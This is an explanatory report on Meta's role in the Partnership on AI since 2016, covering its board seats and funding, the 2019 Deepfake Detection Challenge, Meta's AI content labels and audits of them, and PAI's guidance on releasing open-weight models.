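# Meta and the Partnership on AI since 2016

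## How Facebook helped found the Partnership on AI, and its place there since

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with universities, charities, news organisations and advocacy groups to write voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence. In 2024 it had 128 member organisations, which it calls Partners, in 16 countries, according to its *annual report 24* (2025). Five technology companies, including Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021), announced PAI in September 2016. Facebook helped pay for PAI's first years, sent a succession of senior AI staff to its board, and was still a Partner, as Meta, when PAI published its annual report for 2025.

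### The launch

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its London subsidiary DeepMind announced that they would create a nonprofit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reproduces their joint release. The nonprofit would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices for the field. Members would do research and publish it under an open licence, on subjects including ethics, fairness, privacy, how people and AI systems work together, and the technology's reliability. Each founder promised money and research resources, and the companies promised to share control with academics, user groups and other outsiders.

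The release also stated that the new body did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This was a statement of intention, not a ban, and eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported it with the qualifier "for the moment at least". PAI has since moved much closer to lawmaking. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists work on the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act among the year's achievements, and PAI now offers Partners the chance to help educate policymakers. These activities may not count as lobbying in the legal sense, but a reader of the 2016 release would probably not have expected them.

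The idea came from researchers at the five companies, who, according to eWeek, had been talking for about a year and began informally discussing a joint nonprofit early in 2016. Two of the people involved publicly explained their reasons at the time, though neither described the conversations. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of "breaking down barriers between AI teams" at rival companies. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond and co-chaired the new group, gave a fuller account in *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, published by the business site Xconomy. He described a race in which the company with slightly better algorithms wins far more attention, which pushes everyone to go faster. Research on the social and ethical consequences had not kept up, and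 that gap was part of the reason for PAI.

In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, the journalist Parloff (2016) judged that the companies were also trying, at least in part, to defuse public fears about AI, from job losses to science-fiction scenarios of machines taking over. The two motives are compatible, since a company can want better answers to ethical questions and also want the public to know it is looking for them.

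Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, represented the company in the partnership's founding. He was a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in translation and image recognition. He joined Horvitz, Suleyman and Francesca Rossi of IBM at the launch event in New York, and the release described the four of them, and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, as founding members. LeCun also became Facebook's first representative on the board. In a statement that Parloff quoted, he wrote that industry researchers "take very seriously the trust people have in us" to advance the field with regard for human values. He does not seem to have published an account of the talks. There is good evidence that Facebook was involved from the start, but very little about whether it pushed for the project or simply went along with it.

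Apple joined a few months later, in January 2017, when PAI added Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company behind Apple's voice assistant Siri, to its board along with six other people. PAI set the first board meeting for 3 February, according to Ravipati's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*. Five companies had announced PAI, and with Apple, six had seats when the board first met. The timeline in PAI's *Progress Through Partnership*, made for its tenth anniversary, lists five founding companies, without Apple, but elsewhere PAI treats Apple as a founding Partner too.

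### Who decides and who pays

PAI wrote its promise to share control into its bylaws, which require as many directors from nonprofit organisations as from companies, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page. The first full board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat that rotated between them every year. The board has since grown and kept this balance. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, in a version from before the changes of August 2025, lists eighteen directors, nine from companies and nine from nonprofits, if the BBC, a public broadcaster, is counted as a nonprofit. Facebook's share of the company seats fell from one of five in the original plan to one of nine.

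PAI's directors oversee the organisation's finances and conduct, and they guide and approve its overall research and strategy, but they do not decide what an individual project concludes or recommends. PAI says this rule is meant to keep directors from dictating results, including when those results run against the founding companies' profit interests. A Meta director could therefore help decide whether PAI should work on manipulated video, for example, but would have no authority to rewrite the resulting advice. A director who also employs the experts on a subject may have other ways of being heard, and critics have long complained that companies dominate PAI.

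Organisations can apply to join at any time of year. The board must approve each application, so existing members' representatives help decide who joins. Once admitted, a company makes a charitable contribution every year.

PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support. Legally, the money is an unrestricted gift, so the company cannot attach it to a particular project and gets no goods or services in return. The rule is meant to stop a funder from steering the agenda by paying only for the work it likes, and it does. But a company that dislikes PAI's direction can still stop giving altogether, and how much that threat matters depends on the company's share of the budget.

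The six founding companies, including Facebook, initially supported PAI with multi-year grants. They did not disclose the sum, according to Xconomy. ProPublica's summaries of PAI's tax filings, on its page *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, show that PAI took in about $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 combined and spent $3.8 million. It had net assets of $13.9 million at the end of 2018, then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, which left it with $6.6 million at the end of 2023. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the founders' grants arrived early and PAI spent them slowly, though the summaries do not separate the companies' money from anyone else's.

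Companies still supplied more of PAI's revenue than philanthropy did in 2025, 53% to 47%, according to the Partnership on AI. PAI's total revenue in 2024 was $9.0 million. If 2025 was similar, all the corporate funders together gave a little under $5 million, which is a lot for PAI but trivial for a company of Meta's size.

Meta's contribution is not public. The Partnership on AI's most recent filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), covers 2024. The copy PAI posted names no donor and includes no schedule of contributors. ProPublica's summaries of the earlier returns don't give any company's contribution either.

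The 2024 return gives some indication of how much PAI relies on large donors. To keep its status as a public charity, PAI has to show that it does not depend too heavily on a few sources, so it calculates how much each donor gave over five years in excess of 2% of PAI's total support. Total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, which put the threshold at about $700,000 per donor. The excess came to $15.0 million of the $33.3 million in contributions. Large donors' true share must be higher, because the calculation leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them.

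PAI therefore relies on a limited number of large donors, but the calculation doesn't show whether Meta is one of them. It covers private foundations as well as companies, and it would leave out a company that gave $100,000 a year. People who argue that Meta's money buys influence at PAI, or that it is too small to do so, are doing so without knowing how much Meta gives.

### Facebook's seat on the board

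LeCun held the seat through PAI's first years, and then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of engineering in AI at Facebook, replaced him. The date is a little uncertain because the announcement, the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, is undated. It also introduced Jerremy Holland as Apple's new director, and Holland later spoke of having served since 2018. ProPublica lists both men as directors in PAI's return for 2017, but PAI would have prepared that return the following year and may have entered the board as it then stood, so 2018 remains the best guess.

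LeCun ran a research laboratory, while Candela had built Facebook's applied machine learning team, which made the platform on which all of the company's AI products ran, and had by then turned to the ethics of AI. Candela was probably the Facebook director best placed to carry an idea from PAI into the company's products. Candela's statement on joining was more general, however. It focused on the risks of relying on AI for decisions by "a judge, a doctor or a recruiter", which were outside Facebook's main line of business.

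Candela appears in the tax returns up to the one for 2021. Joelle Pineau followed as a director in October 2022, a year after Facebook became Meta. Pineau was then managing director of Meta AI and taught computer science at McGill University in Montreal. In the Partnership on AI's notice of the appointment, *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*, Pineau called PAI the best organisation for bringing different voices together on AI research and its effects. The return for 2022 lists Pineau as a director but not Candela, which suggests that Meta's seat may have been empty for some months before October.

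A year later, on 4 October 2023, Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Holland would succeed Horvitz as chair, and that Pineau and Jatin Aythora, head of research and development at the BBC, would be vice-chairs. This put Meta in the board's leadership for the first time. The role was still part-time and unpaid. In the 2024 return, PAI estimated that its outside directors worked an hour or two a week, though such estimates tend to be nominal.

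The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that Pineau, by then the public face of Meta's practice of releasing its models openly, would leave the company at the end of May after eight years. Fortune ran the story as *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). It is much less clear what happened to Pineau's seat at PAI.

On 14 August 2025 Partnership on AI announced three new directors and three departures. Helen King of Google DeepMind replaced Ben Coppin of DeepMind, and Roslyn Docktor of IBM replaced Rossi, also of IBM, who was the last of the five original company researchers on the board. The third new director, Christina Colclough, runs The Why Not Lab, an organisation concerned with technology and workers' rights. None of the new directors came from Meta. PAI did not mention Pineau among those leaving, although Pineau had been due to leave Meta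 about eleven weeks earlier.

The board's leadership next changed in 2026, when Partnership on AI appointed Aythora to succeed Holland as chair. The new vice-chairs were Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. The first two permanent chairs had come from Microsoft and Apple, both founding companies. None of the three people now leading the board comes from a founding company, and Meta no longer has a vice-chair.

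At least one stored copy of the *Our Team* page still lists Pineau as vice-chair for Meta. That copy also lists Coppin and Rossi as directors and Holland as chair, so it is out of date and is not evidence of Pineau's current role. LeCun and several other former directors are on Partnership on AI's list of "ChangeMakers", but being on that list does not make them board members.

As of December 2026, PAI has not publicly identified anyone as Meta's director since Pineau left the company. Most likely, Meta has had no one on the board since the middle of 2025. PAI described its founding companies' directors as serving on behalf of their institutions, so Pineau probably did not continue to represent Meta after leaving, and PAI has usually announced new directors when they join. Meta may still have a replacement whom PAI has not announced. The bylaws, as PAI has publicly described them, guarantee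 an even split between companies and nonprofits but not a permanent seat for any founder, so an empty Meta seat would break no stated rule.

The evidence about Meta's membership is firmer than the evidence about its place on the board. PAI's annual report for 2025, published in March 2026, lists Meta as a Partner, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn since. In late 2026, PAI's home page also named Meta as one of the companies whose multi-year grants supported PAI at the beginning. Because that passage is about PAI's origins, the March list remains the best evidence that Meta is still a member.

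## Manipulated media, from the 2019 deepfake contest to AI labels

In September 2019 Facebook launched a public contest to find software that could recognise deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. PAI, Microsoft and researchers from eight universities joined the launch. By 2026, Meta and PAI's work on manipulated media was mostly about how to label it.

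### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Each entrant wrote a program that estimated how likely a short video was to be fake. The prizes totaled $1 million. The contest ran from December 2019 to the end of March 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In all, 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

Programs like these learn from examples, but the existing collections of deepfakes were small and often used footage of people without their consent. Facebook hired actors instead. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe filming 3,426 actors in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, all of whom agreed to have their faces altered. The finished dataset has 128,154 clips showing 960 of the actors, and 104,500 of the clips are fakes.

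Facebook made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, the method behind popular face-swapping software. An encoder learns what two people's faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and two decoders each learn to redraw one person's face. Running a frame of the first person through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face in the first person's pose.

Entrants could follow their progress on a public leaderboard, but Facebook chose the winners using 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen. These included deepfakes from the internet, along with makeup tutorials and other clips likely to confuse a detector. The best model on the leaderboard had classified 82.56% of videos correctly, but no model exceeded 65.18% on the hidden videos. The model that achieved that score, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the leaderboard.

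Facebook ranked the entries by log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Seferbekov's winning model scored 0.428, better than the 0.693 that a program would have scored by answering "50%" for every video. Still, Facebook called detection an unsolved problem and suggested looking beyond the image to its context and provenance, meaning where a file came from and what has happened to it since.

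The contest's scores are out of date because it dealt with face swaps, whereas AI tools can now generate an entire scene. Researchers still struggle to detect fakes in unfamiliar conditions. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* reports on a competition with 337 participants that tested detectors on degraded images, on the grounds that a detector that fails after slight degradation is "nearly worthless in the real world".

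PAI advised on the rules of the 2019 contest. Its AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the models, according to Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*. The committee included Amazon, Microsoft, the BBC, The New York Times and WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video. Facebook also had a seat, so it helped advise on its own contest. PAI did not identify a rule that changed because of the committee, so it is hard to know how much difference the advice made.

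In March 2020, PAI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* introduced six lessons. Its main recommendation was that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups should get better access to detection tools, while people making malicious fakes should not, because they could use the tools to learn how to avoid detection. These aims conflict when a tool is published, because everyone gets access to it. Facebook said it was helping the winners publish their code, after academic partners had tried to fool the models.

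In 2020 PAI also published principles for how platforms should label manipulated media. Twitter had put such a label on a video shared by President Trump that June. PAI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* discusses the episode and describes the task as identifying content that deceives or misleads. That category is narrower than all media altered by software, and the difference caused problems for Meta in 2024.

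### The Synthetic Media Framework

PAI launched its Synthetic Media Framework in February 2023, after a year of work with more than 50 organisations. Its practices are voluntary, and PAI cannot enforce them. The Framework divides the field into Builders, who make the tools; Creators, who use them; and Distributors, such as social networks, which carry the resulting media. Meta is a Builder because it offers an image generator and a Distributor because it runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

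Much of the guidance concerns disclosure. Direct disclosure is something a viewer can see, such as a label under a picture. Indirect disclosure is a signal that software can read, such as an invisible watermark or metadata recording the file's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with Meta on its steering committee, maintains a standard for such metadata, known as Content Credentials.

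Labels on social networks often depend on these hidden signals. The Builder's tool writes a signal into the file. When someone uploads the file, the Distributor's software looks for the signal and displays a label if it finds it. If the tool never wrote the signal, or someone removed it, the platform must rely on the user's honesty or on a detector.

Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) used the first case studies to set out PAI's expectations. Builders and Creators should adopt indirect disclosure so that Distributors can use it, and should do some moderation themselves rather than leave it all to the platforms. Creators should get consent from real people whose likeness they use. Creative work also needs labels, but different ones from news. PAI also wrote that voluntary commitments should complement government regulation, not replace it.

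Meta joined the Framework on 14 June 2023, together with Microsoft, four months after the launch. TikTok and OpenAI had been among the ten original supporters. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the chance to develop "a nuanced approach to educating people about generated media". Like every supporter, Meta agreed to publish a case study of how it applied the Framework. The announcement set no deadline and no target for how much content Meta would label.

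### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta said in February 2024 that it would label images from its own generator with visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that this combination was in line with PAI's recommended practices.

In May 2024 Meta began labelling a much wider range of images, video and audio as "Made with AI". The label appeared when Meta's software detected a standard AI signal in an image, or when users disclosed that they had used AI. Because of these signals, even minor edits made with AI features in photo-editing software could trigger the label, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Creators were surprised to find it on their work. The photography site The Phoblographer described a "monumental backlash" over real photographs that Meta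 had marked as artificial.

Meta then renamed the label "AI info", to cover content made or edited with AI. The new label was more accurate for retouched photographs, which may well involve some AI, but it was also vaguer. Viewers can't tell from the label alone whether an image shows a real event with a retouched sky or an event that never happened.

People can click on the label to learn more, but very few do. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. On Facebook the rate was about seven per 100,000. These views include repeat views by the same person, which lowers the rate, but Meta still can't count on most viewers reading the information behind the label.

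On 19 November 2024, PAI published Meta's case study along with four others, from Microsoft, the authentication company Truepic, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024). Meta's study concluded that the mere presence of AI is a poor guide to what viewers need to know. PAI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* quoted Meta's prediction that AI would soon be part of much of what people see online, and recommended distinguishing material from immaterial edits. Material uses include photorealistic content, content about elections or current events, and changes that show people doing or saying things they never did. Colour correction and noise removal are usually immaterial. PAI admitted that no list would settle every case, because a colour correction could, for example, change a politician's skin colour.

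The companies' evidence supported the distinction. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* reported that most AI edits on one unnamed platform were cosmetic or artistic. One platform had also found that many creators didn't know they had used AI at all, which makes it risky to rely on users to label their own work. Some platforms nevertheless preferred to label too much, especially with so many elections in 2024. The columnist Dave Lee similarly argued that annoying photographers was a much smaller problem for Meta than letting fake images influence an election.

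User complaints explain the change of wording more than PAI's guidance does. PAI's own title for the case study credits "user feedback", and PAI's advice on material edits drew on Meta's experience, so it came later.

Meta gives most of the credit for its decision to label more widely to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which reviews its content decisions independently. After examining a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, the Board recommended in February 2024 that Meta label such media instead of removing it. Meta also mentions "engagement with external stakeholders", which could include PAI but doesn't name it. Meta had been a Framework supporter for eight months by then, so PAI may well have influenced its choice to combine visible labels with hidden signals. But C2PA and IPTC were also promoting hidden signals, so the resemblance between Meta's plan and PAI's advice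 doesn't show where Meta got the idea. PAI's clearest contribution was the published case study, which Meta had to provide as a supporter.

### How much AI content Instagram labels

Hundreds of millions of posts carried the "AI info" label in October 2024, but Meta's figures don't show how many AI posts went without one. Outside auditors have tried to find out by posting AI content themselves and checking whether Meta labeled it.

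Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published the first of its two audits in October 2025. Over three weeks, it had put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55%. Meta and Google regularly missed content from their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on a second round, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

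| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | roughly 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Instagram was the only platform that had not improved since October. Meta also did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai website, although it helps steer the group that promotes them. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, which showed that the system can work.

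The sample is small, and Indicator's posts aren't typical of what people see on Instagram. But this should have been a fairly easy test, because the content came from large companies that have promised to help identify it. Instagram would probably do worse on content from tools that leave no signal. The research group AI Forensics looked at top search results instead of posting its own content, and found that Instagram had labelled three of the 13 AI posts (23%), which is weak support for the same conclusion. Neither of Indicator's audits covered Facebook.

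Meta declined to comment on the record about the 2025 audit but did not dispute its findings. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Claire Leibowicz, who leads PAI's work on synthetic media, called for "rigorous verification" and asked companies to identify any real technical obstacles instead of using complexity "as a shield for inaction". Four months earlier, in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) had recommended internal audits of companies' practices, with outside verification for high-stakes uses.

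One reason for Instagram's low score may be a gap in Meta's rules. Meta can require users to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not still images. Those get a label only if Meta's systems detect AI, and Meta acknowledges that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. In 2024, some photographers got unwanted labels because their software left signals in their files, but a fake without those signals can go unlabelled. Instagram has since introduced a label for AI creators, but using it is optional, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

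### The Oversight Board's decisions

The Oversight Board has found similar weaknesses in individual cases. In November 2025 it ruled on an altered video of a protest concerning Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. It agreed with Meta that the post could stay up, but decided that it needed a "High-Risk" label, a stronger warning for content likely to deceive the public about something important.

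A more serious case arose during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when a Facebook page claiming to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its fact-checkers reviewed it. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta maintained that the video needed no AI label. In March 2026, the Board decided in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label.

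The Board particularly criticized how Meta labels video. Even the ordinary "AI info" label depended on users disclosing their use of AI or on someone referring the post to Meta's policy team, which rarely happened. The Board made seven recommendations, including Content Credentials on everything Meta's own tools produce and a separate set of rules for AI content.

Meta replied on 8 May 2026. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by the Board's co-chair, Mansour, Meta declined to write separate rules and said that its crisis procedures already covered another recommendation. It described three others as partly implemented, including work on Content Credentials, watermarks and detection. It was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for users who fail to disclose AI. Mansour objected that some earlier recommendations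 had remained under assessment for more than two years, but noted that Meta had fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, of the opposition politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. Meta did not label it. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) explains that the video seemed to be a joke and was therefore unlikely to pose a high risk of deceiving the public. This is a reasonable argument against removing the video but a weaker one against labelling it. The video concerned an election and appeared to show a real person doing something that never happened, which are two of PAI's examples of material AI use. PAI also advises labelling creative work. According to WITNESS, the Board never ruled on the case because the video was no longer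 online.

Meta also cited satire as a reason for not labelling a deepfake of a Scottish councillor, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision and this time went further than a label, finding that Facebook should remove the video as hate speech against refugees. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reports that the Board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine more recommendations.

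### The EU code

In July 2026 Meta announced that it would sign the code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, presented this as a continuation of the work Meta had begun in February 2024. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) named PAI and C2PA as forums through which Meta was developing ways to identify AI content, and mentioned a research demonstration of a tool for recognising images made with Meta AI.

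Reinisch also warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and complicate regulation for companies. PAI shares part of this concern and wants platforms to agree on common symbols, because inconsistent ones confuse viewers and help people who want to deceive them. But PAI also wants all media, including authentic photographs, to carry information about its origin, with prominent labels for high-risk content and subtler ones for the rest. Instagram would have to disclose much more than it does now to meet that standard.

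## Releasing models, from publication norms to guidance on open weights

PAI has also advised on how developers should release AI models. Meta has more at stake than most Partners because it has often let outsiders download its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

### The 2021 recommendations and OPT-175B

In May 2021, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations for publishing research that someone might misuse, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. PAI wanted researchers to report in their papers what the work contributes and why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it took. The computing figure helps other scientists reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. It also indicates how much a malicious group would have to spend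 to train a similar model.

PAI thought researchers should publish most work as widely as possible, and withhold work or release it in stages only in rare cases where the risks outweighed the benefits. Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook AI Research was among the people who gave feedback on the paper.

A year later Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta built it to match OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use through a paid service but could not inspect. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) introduced their release decisions with the words "Following the recommendations for individual researchers generated by the Partnership for [sic] AI". They also cited guidance from the US standards agency NIST. They connected this advice with their decisions to publish the logbook of the training run, publish the code, and give researchers access to the weights.

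The logbook is the closest match to what PAI had asked for. It records the training run day by day, including problems that papers usually leave out. Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Zhang and colleagues also reported using 992 graphics processors. They estimated carbon emissions at 75 tonnes, or about twice that including experiments and downtime.

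The connection with the weights is looser, since PAI had not asked individual researchers to release any. Meta released the smaller OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for the largest one, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. This cautious approach to openness fits PAI's advice reasonably well, but Meta had already released other language models, so it probably did not need PAI to persuade it to share this one.

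In the paper, the team also reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and they considered the technology premature for commercial use. But they did not use the known methods for reducing toxicity, because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3.

### How the Deployment Guidance works

The 2021 paper dealt mainly with research. PAI noted that the line between publishing AI research and launching a product is often unclear, and left the rules for products to later work. That work began with meetings of a PAI steering committee in 2022 and a workshop with IBM in April 2023. On 24 October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Partnership on AI (2023) published a draft of the Deployment Guidance in London and invited comments until 15 January.

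Harrison Rudolph of Meta was one of 15 people in the working group, alongside staff from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research and policy organisations. PAI cautioned that the text did not necessarily represent the views of contributors or their employers. Meta's Joelle Pineau, then a vice-chair of PAI's board, publicly endorsed the draft, particularly as a framework for releasing models "through an open approach". Pineau also said PAI had been invaluable as companies like Meta worked out how to handle both open and closed releases.

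A developer uses the guidance by answering two questions on PAI's website. The first is how capable the model is. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* offers three categories:

- Specialised models do one narrow thing, such as generating music.
- Advanced models include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. PAI lists Llama, Meta's family of language models, as an example, together with ChatGPT and Claude.
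- Frontier models are general-purpose models that go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

The second question is how the developer plans to release the model. Open access means publishing at least the weights. Under restricted access, people use the model through the developer's interface or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The other options are closed development inside the company and a limited release for research.

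The website then displays a set of guidelines, up to 22 in all. Most have "baseline" practices, which PAI considers the minimum, and more ambitious "recommended" ones. For an advanced model with open weights, such as Llama, the guidelines start with development, when the company should look for new risks, test its security, and set up a process that can stop the release.

Before release, the company should test the model itself, let outside researchers test it, and commission red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It should then publish the results with a "key ingredient list", which can cover the model's size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data. Developers who build on the model need instructions for using it safely, and the licence should prohibit harmful uses.

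After release, the company should follow what users report in public forums, provide a way to report safety incidents, and decide in advance when it would stop supporting the model. Other guidelines, which apply throughout, cover human rights, environmental impact, the pay of people who label training data, and the labelling of AI-generated content.

One of PAI's baseline practices was for developers to build in safety features that users could not easily remove. This was unrealistic for open models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning), which can undo its safety training. PAI pointed out that a company can't recall an open model once other people have built systems on it.

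The guidance is voluntary. In 2023 PAI planned to have a group apply it to yearly case examples and report publicly, much as supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework do. PAI's *Workstream* page for this project lists six publications, the latest from November 2024, and none is a company's report on its own models. Meta had to explain publicly how it applied PAI's advice on labels, but has faced no similar requirement for Llama.

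### Open release at the frontier

PAI generally asks more of developers when a model is more capable or more widely available, but the 2023 draft has no list of guidelines for frontier models with open weights. Instead, PAI advises developers in two short paragraphs to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and says open release might become viable later if they can demonstrate adequate safeguards. The full set of 22 guidelines applies only to frontier models under restricted access.

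In December 2023, Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* summarised PAI's guidance as a recommendation against open release of the most capable models. This is slightly stronger than PAI's wording, which leaves open the possibility of a later release, but both advise against publishing a new frontier model's weights on the first day.

PAI explained its reasoning in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying open models. It argued that frontier models may have dangerous capabilities that nobody expected (Partnership on AI, 2024). Developers can't take the weights back if they discover such a capability after release, and they have trouble monitoring how people use the models. PAI therefore argued that developers should look for the risks and test their safeguards before releasing the weights.

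In most other respects the submission favored open release. PAI argued for a marginal-risk test, under which governments should put special restrictions on open models only where there is evidence that they pose greater or different risks than closed ones. It also endorsed an open letter supporting openness, led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A company like Meta could be comfortable with all of this apart from the exception for frontier models.

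In November 2024 PAI published three checklists. One covers open release of advanced general-purpose models, and the other two cover frontier models under restricted access and in closed development. PAI still has no checklist for open frontier models. The open-model checklist, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, retains the caution from 2023 in a passage on staged release.

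The passage is narrower than the original. It applies the caution to models that can teach themselves beyond the ability of current AI, or that can act in the world, such as by carrying out commands online. The 2023 definition of a frontier model also covered major advances in capability and in the scale of training. However, the frontier checklists keep all four criteria and the original caution is still on PAI's website, so PAI's position on open frontier models has hardly changed.

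The two frontier checklists show what a developer can do when it keeps the weights. Under restricted access, Partnership on AI asks for a "pre-systems card", which sets out the testing plans before research begins. It also asks developers to start with a smaller model, try the full one in limited settings, and control access by checking users' eligibility and limiting how much they can use it. Once people can download a model, these limits no longer work.

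The Partnership on AI (PAI) has a shorter checklist for closed development, which omits outside evaluation, public reporting and monitoring after release. Those omissions make sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, but PAI says the category covers models that a company integrates directly into its products without releasing them, and these can still affect many people. A company with Meta's apps could use this category to justify doing too little, although PAI's definition of restricted access, which includes models "hosted through a proprietary interface", seems to fit a public chatbot better.

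PAI defines frontier models mostly relative to the best existing AI. A company slightly behind its competitors can therefore publish its model's weights under the ordinary guidance, but if it overtakes them, it should at first withhold the weights. PAI's caution would affect Meta's open releases mainly when Meta's models were ahead of its competitors'.

The criterion about taking actions is different because it doesn't depend on what other models can do. Few models met it in 2023, but AI agents that operate software are now common. On PAI's website, a model qualifies as a frontier model if "any" of the criteria apply, which, read literally, now includes many ordinary new models. The 2024 checklists use the vaguer phrase "at least some". The definition needs an update, but PAI's project page lists no new work since these checklists came out.

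### Sharing responsibility for open models

Public comments on the 2023 draft called for more attention to companies other than the original developer. On 11 April 2024 PAI and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, held a workshop on the subject. The resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), came out on 11 July and described 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. It divided the work among the providers that train models, the adapters that fine-tune them, the services that host them, and the developers that build applications. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) welcomed the report as an important step. GitHub has its own interest in how PAI divides these duties, since it hosts about 1.6 million repositories of AI components.

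One of the report's examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent. A provider can remove harmful material from its training data, and an adapter can add filters. A hosting service can take down models customised to make such images. Application developers can detect misuse, and social networks can limit how far the images spread.

Meta has several of these roles. Srikumar and colleagues list Llama 3 as an example of an open model, Meta AI's website as an application, and Facebook as a distribution platform. Meta therefore can't hand all the responsibility for misuse of open models to other companies. Even if someone else adapts and hosts the model, Meta may be able to stop the resulting images on Facebook.

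The report also cites studies suggesting that dividing the work among so many organisations can leave some responsibilities neglected. PAI's November checklist, which adopts the same 15 measures, makes hosting services and application developers, but not model providers, responsible for penalising people who break the rules. This is realistic, because Meta can't suspend someone who is running Llama on a private computer, but perhaps nobody else can either.

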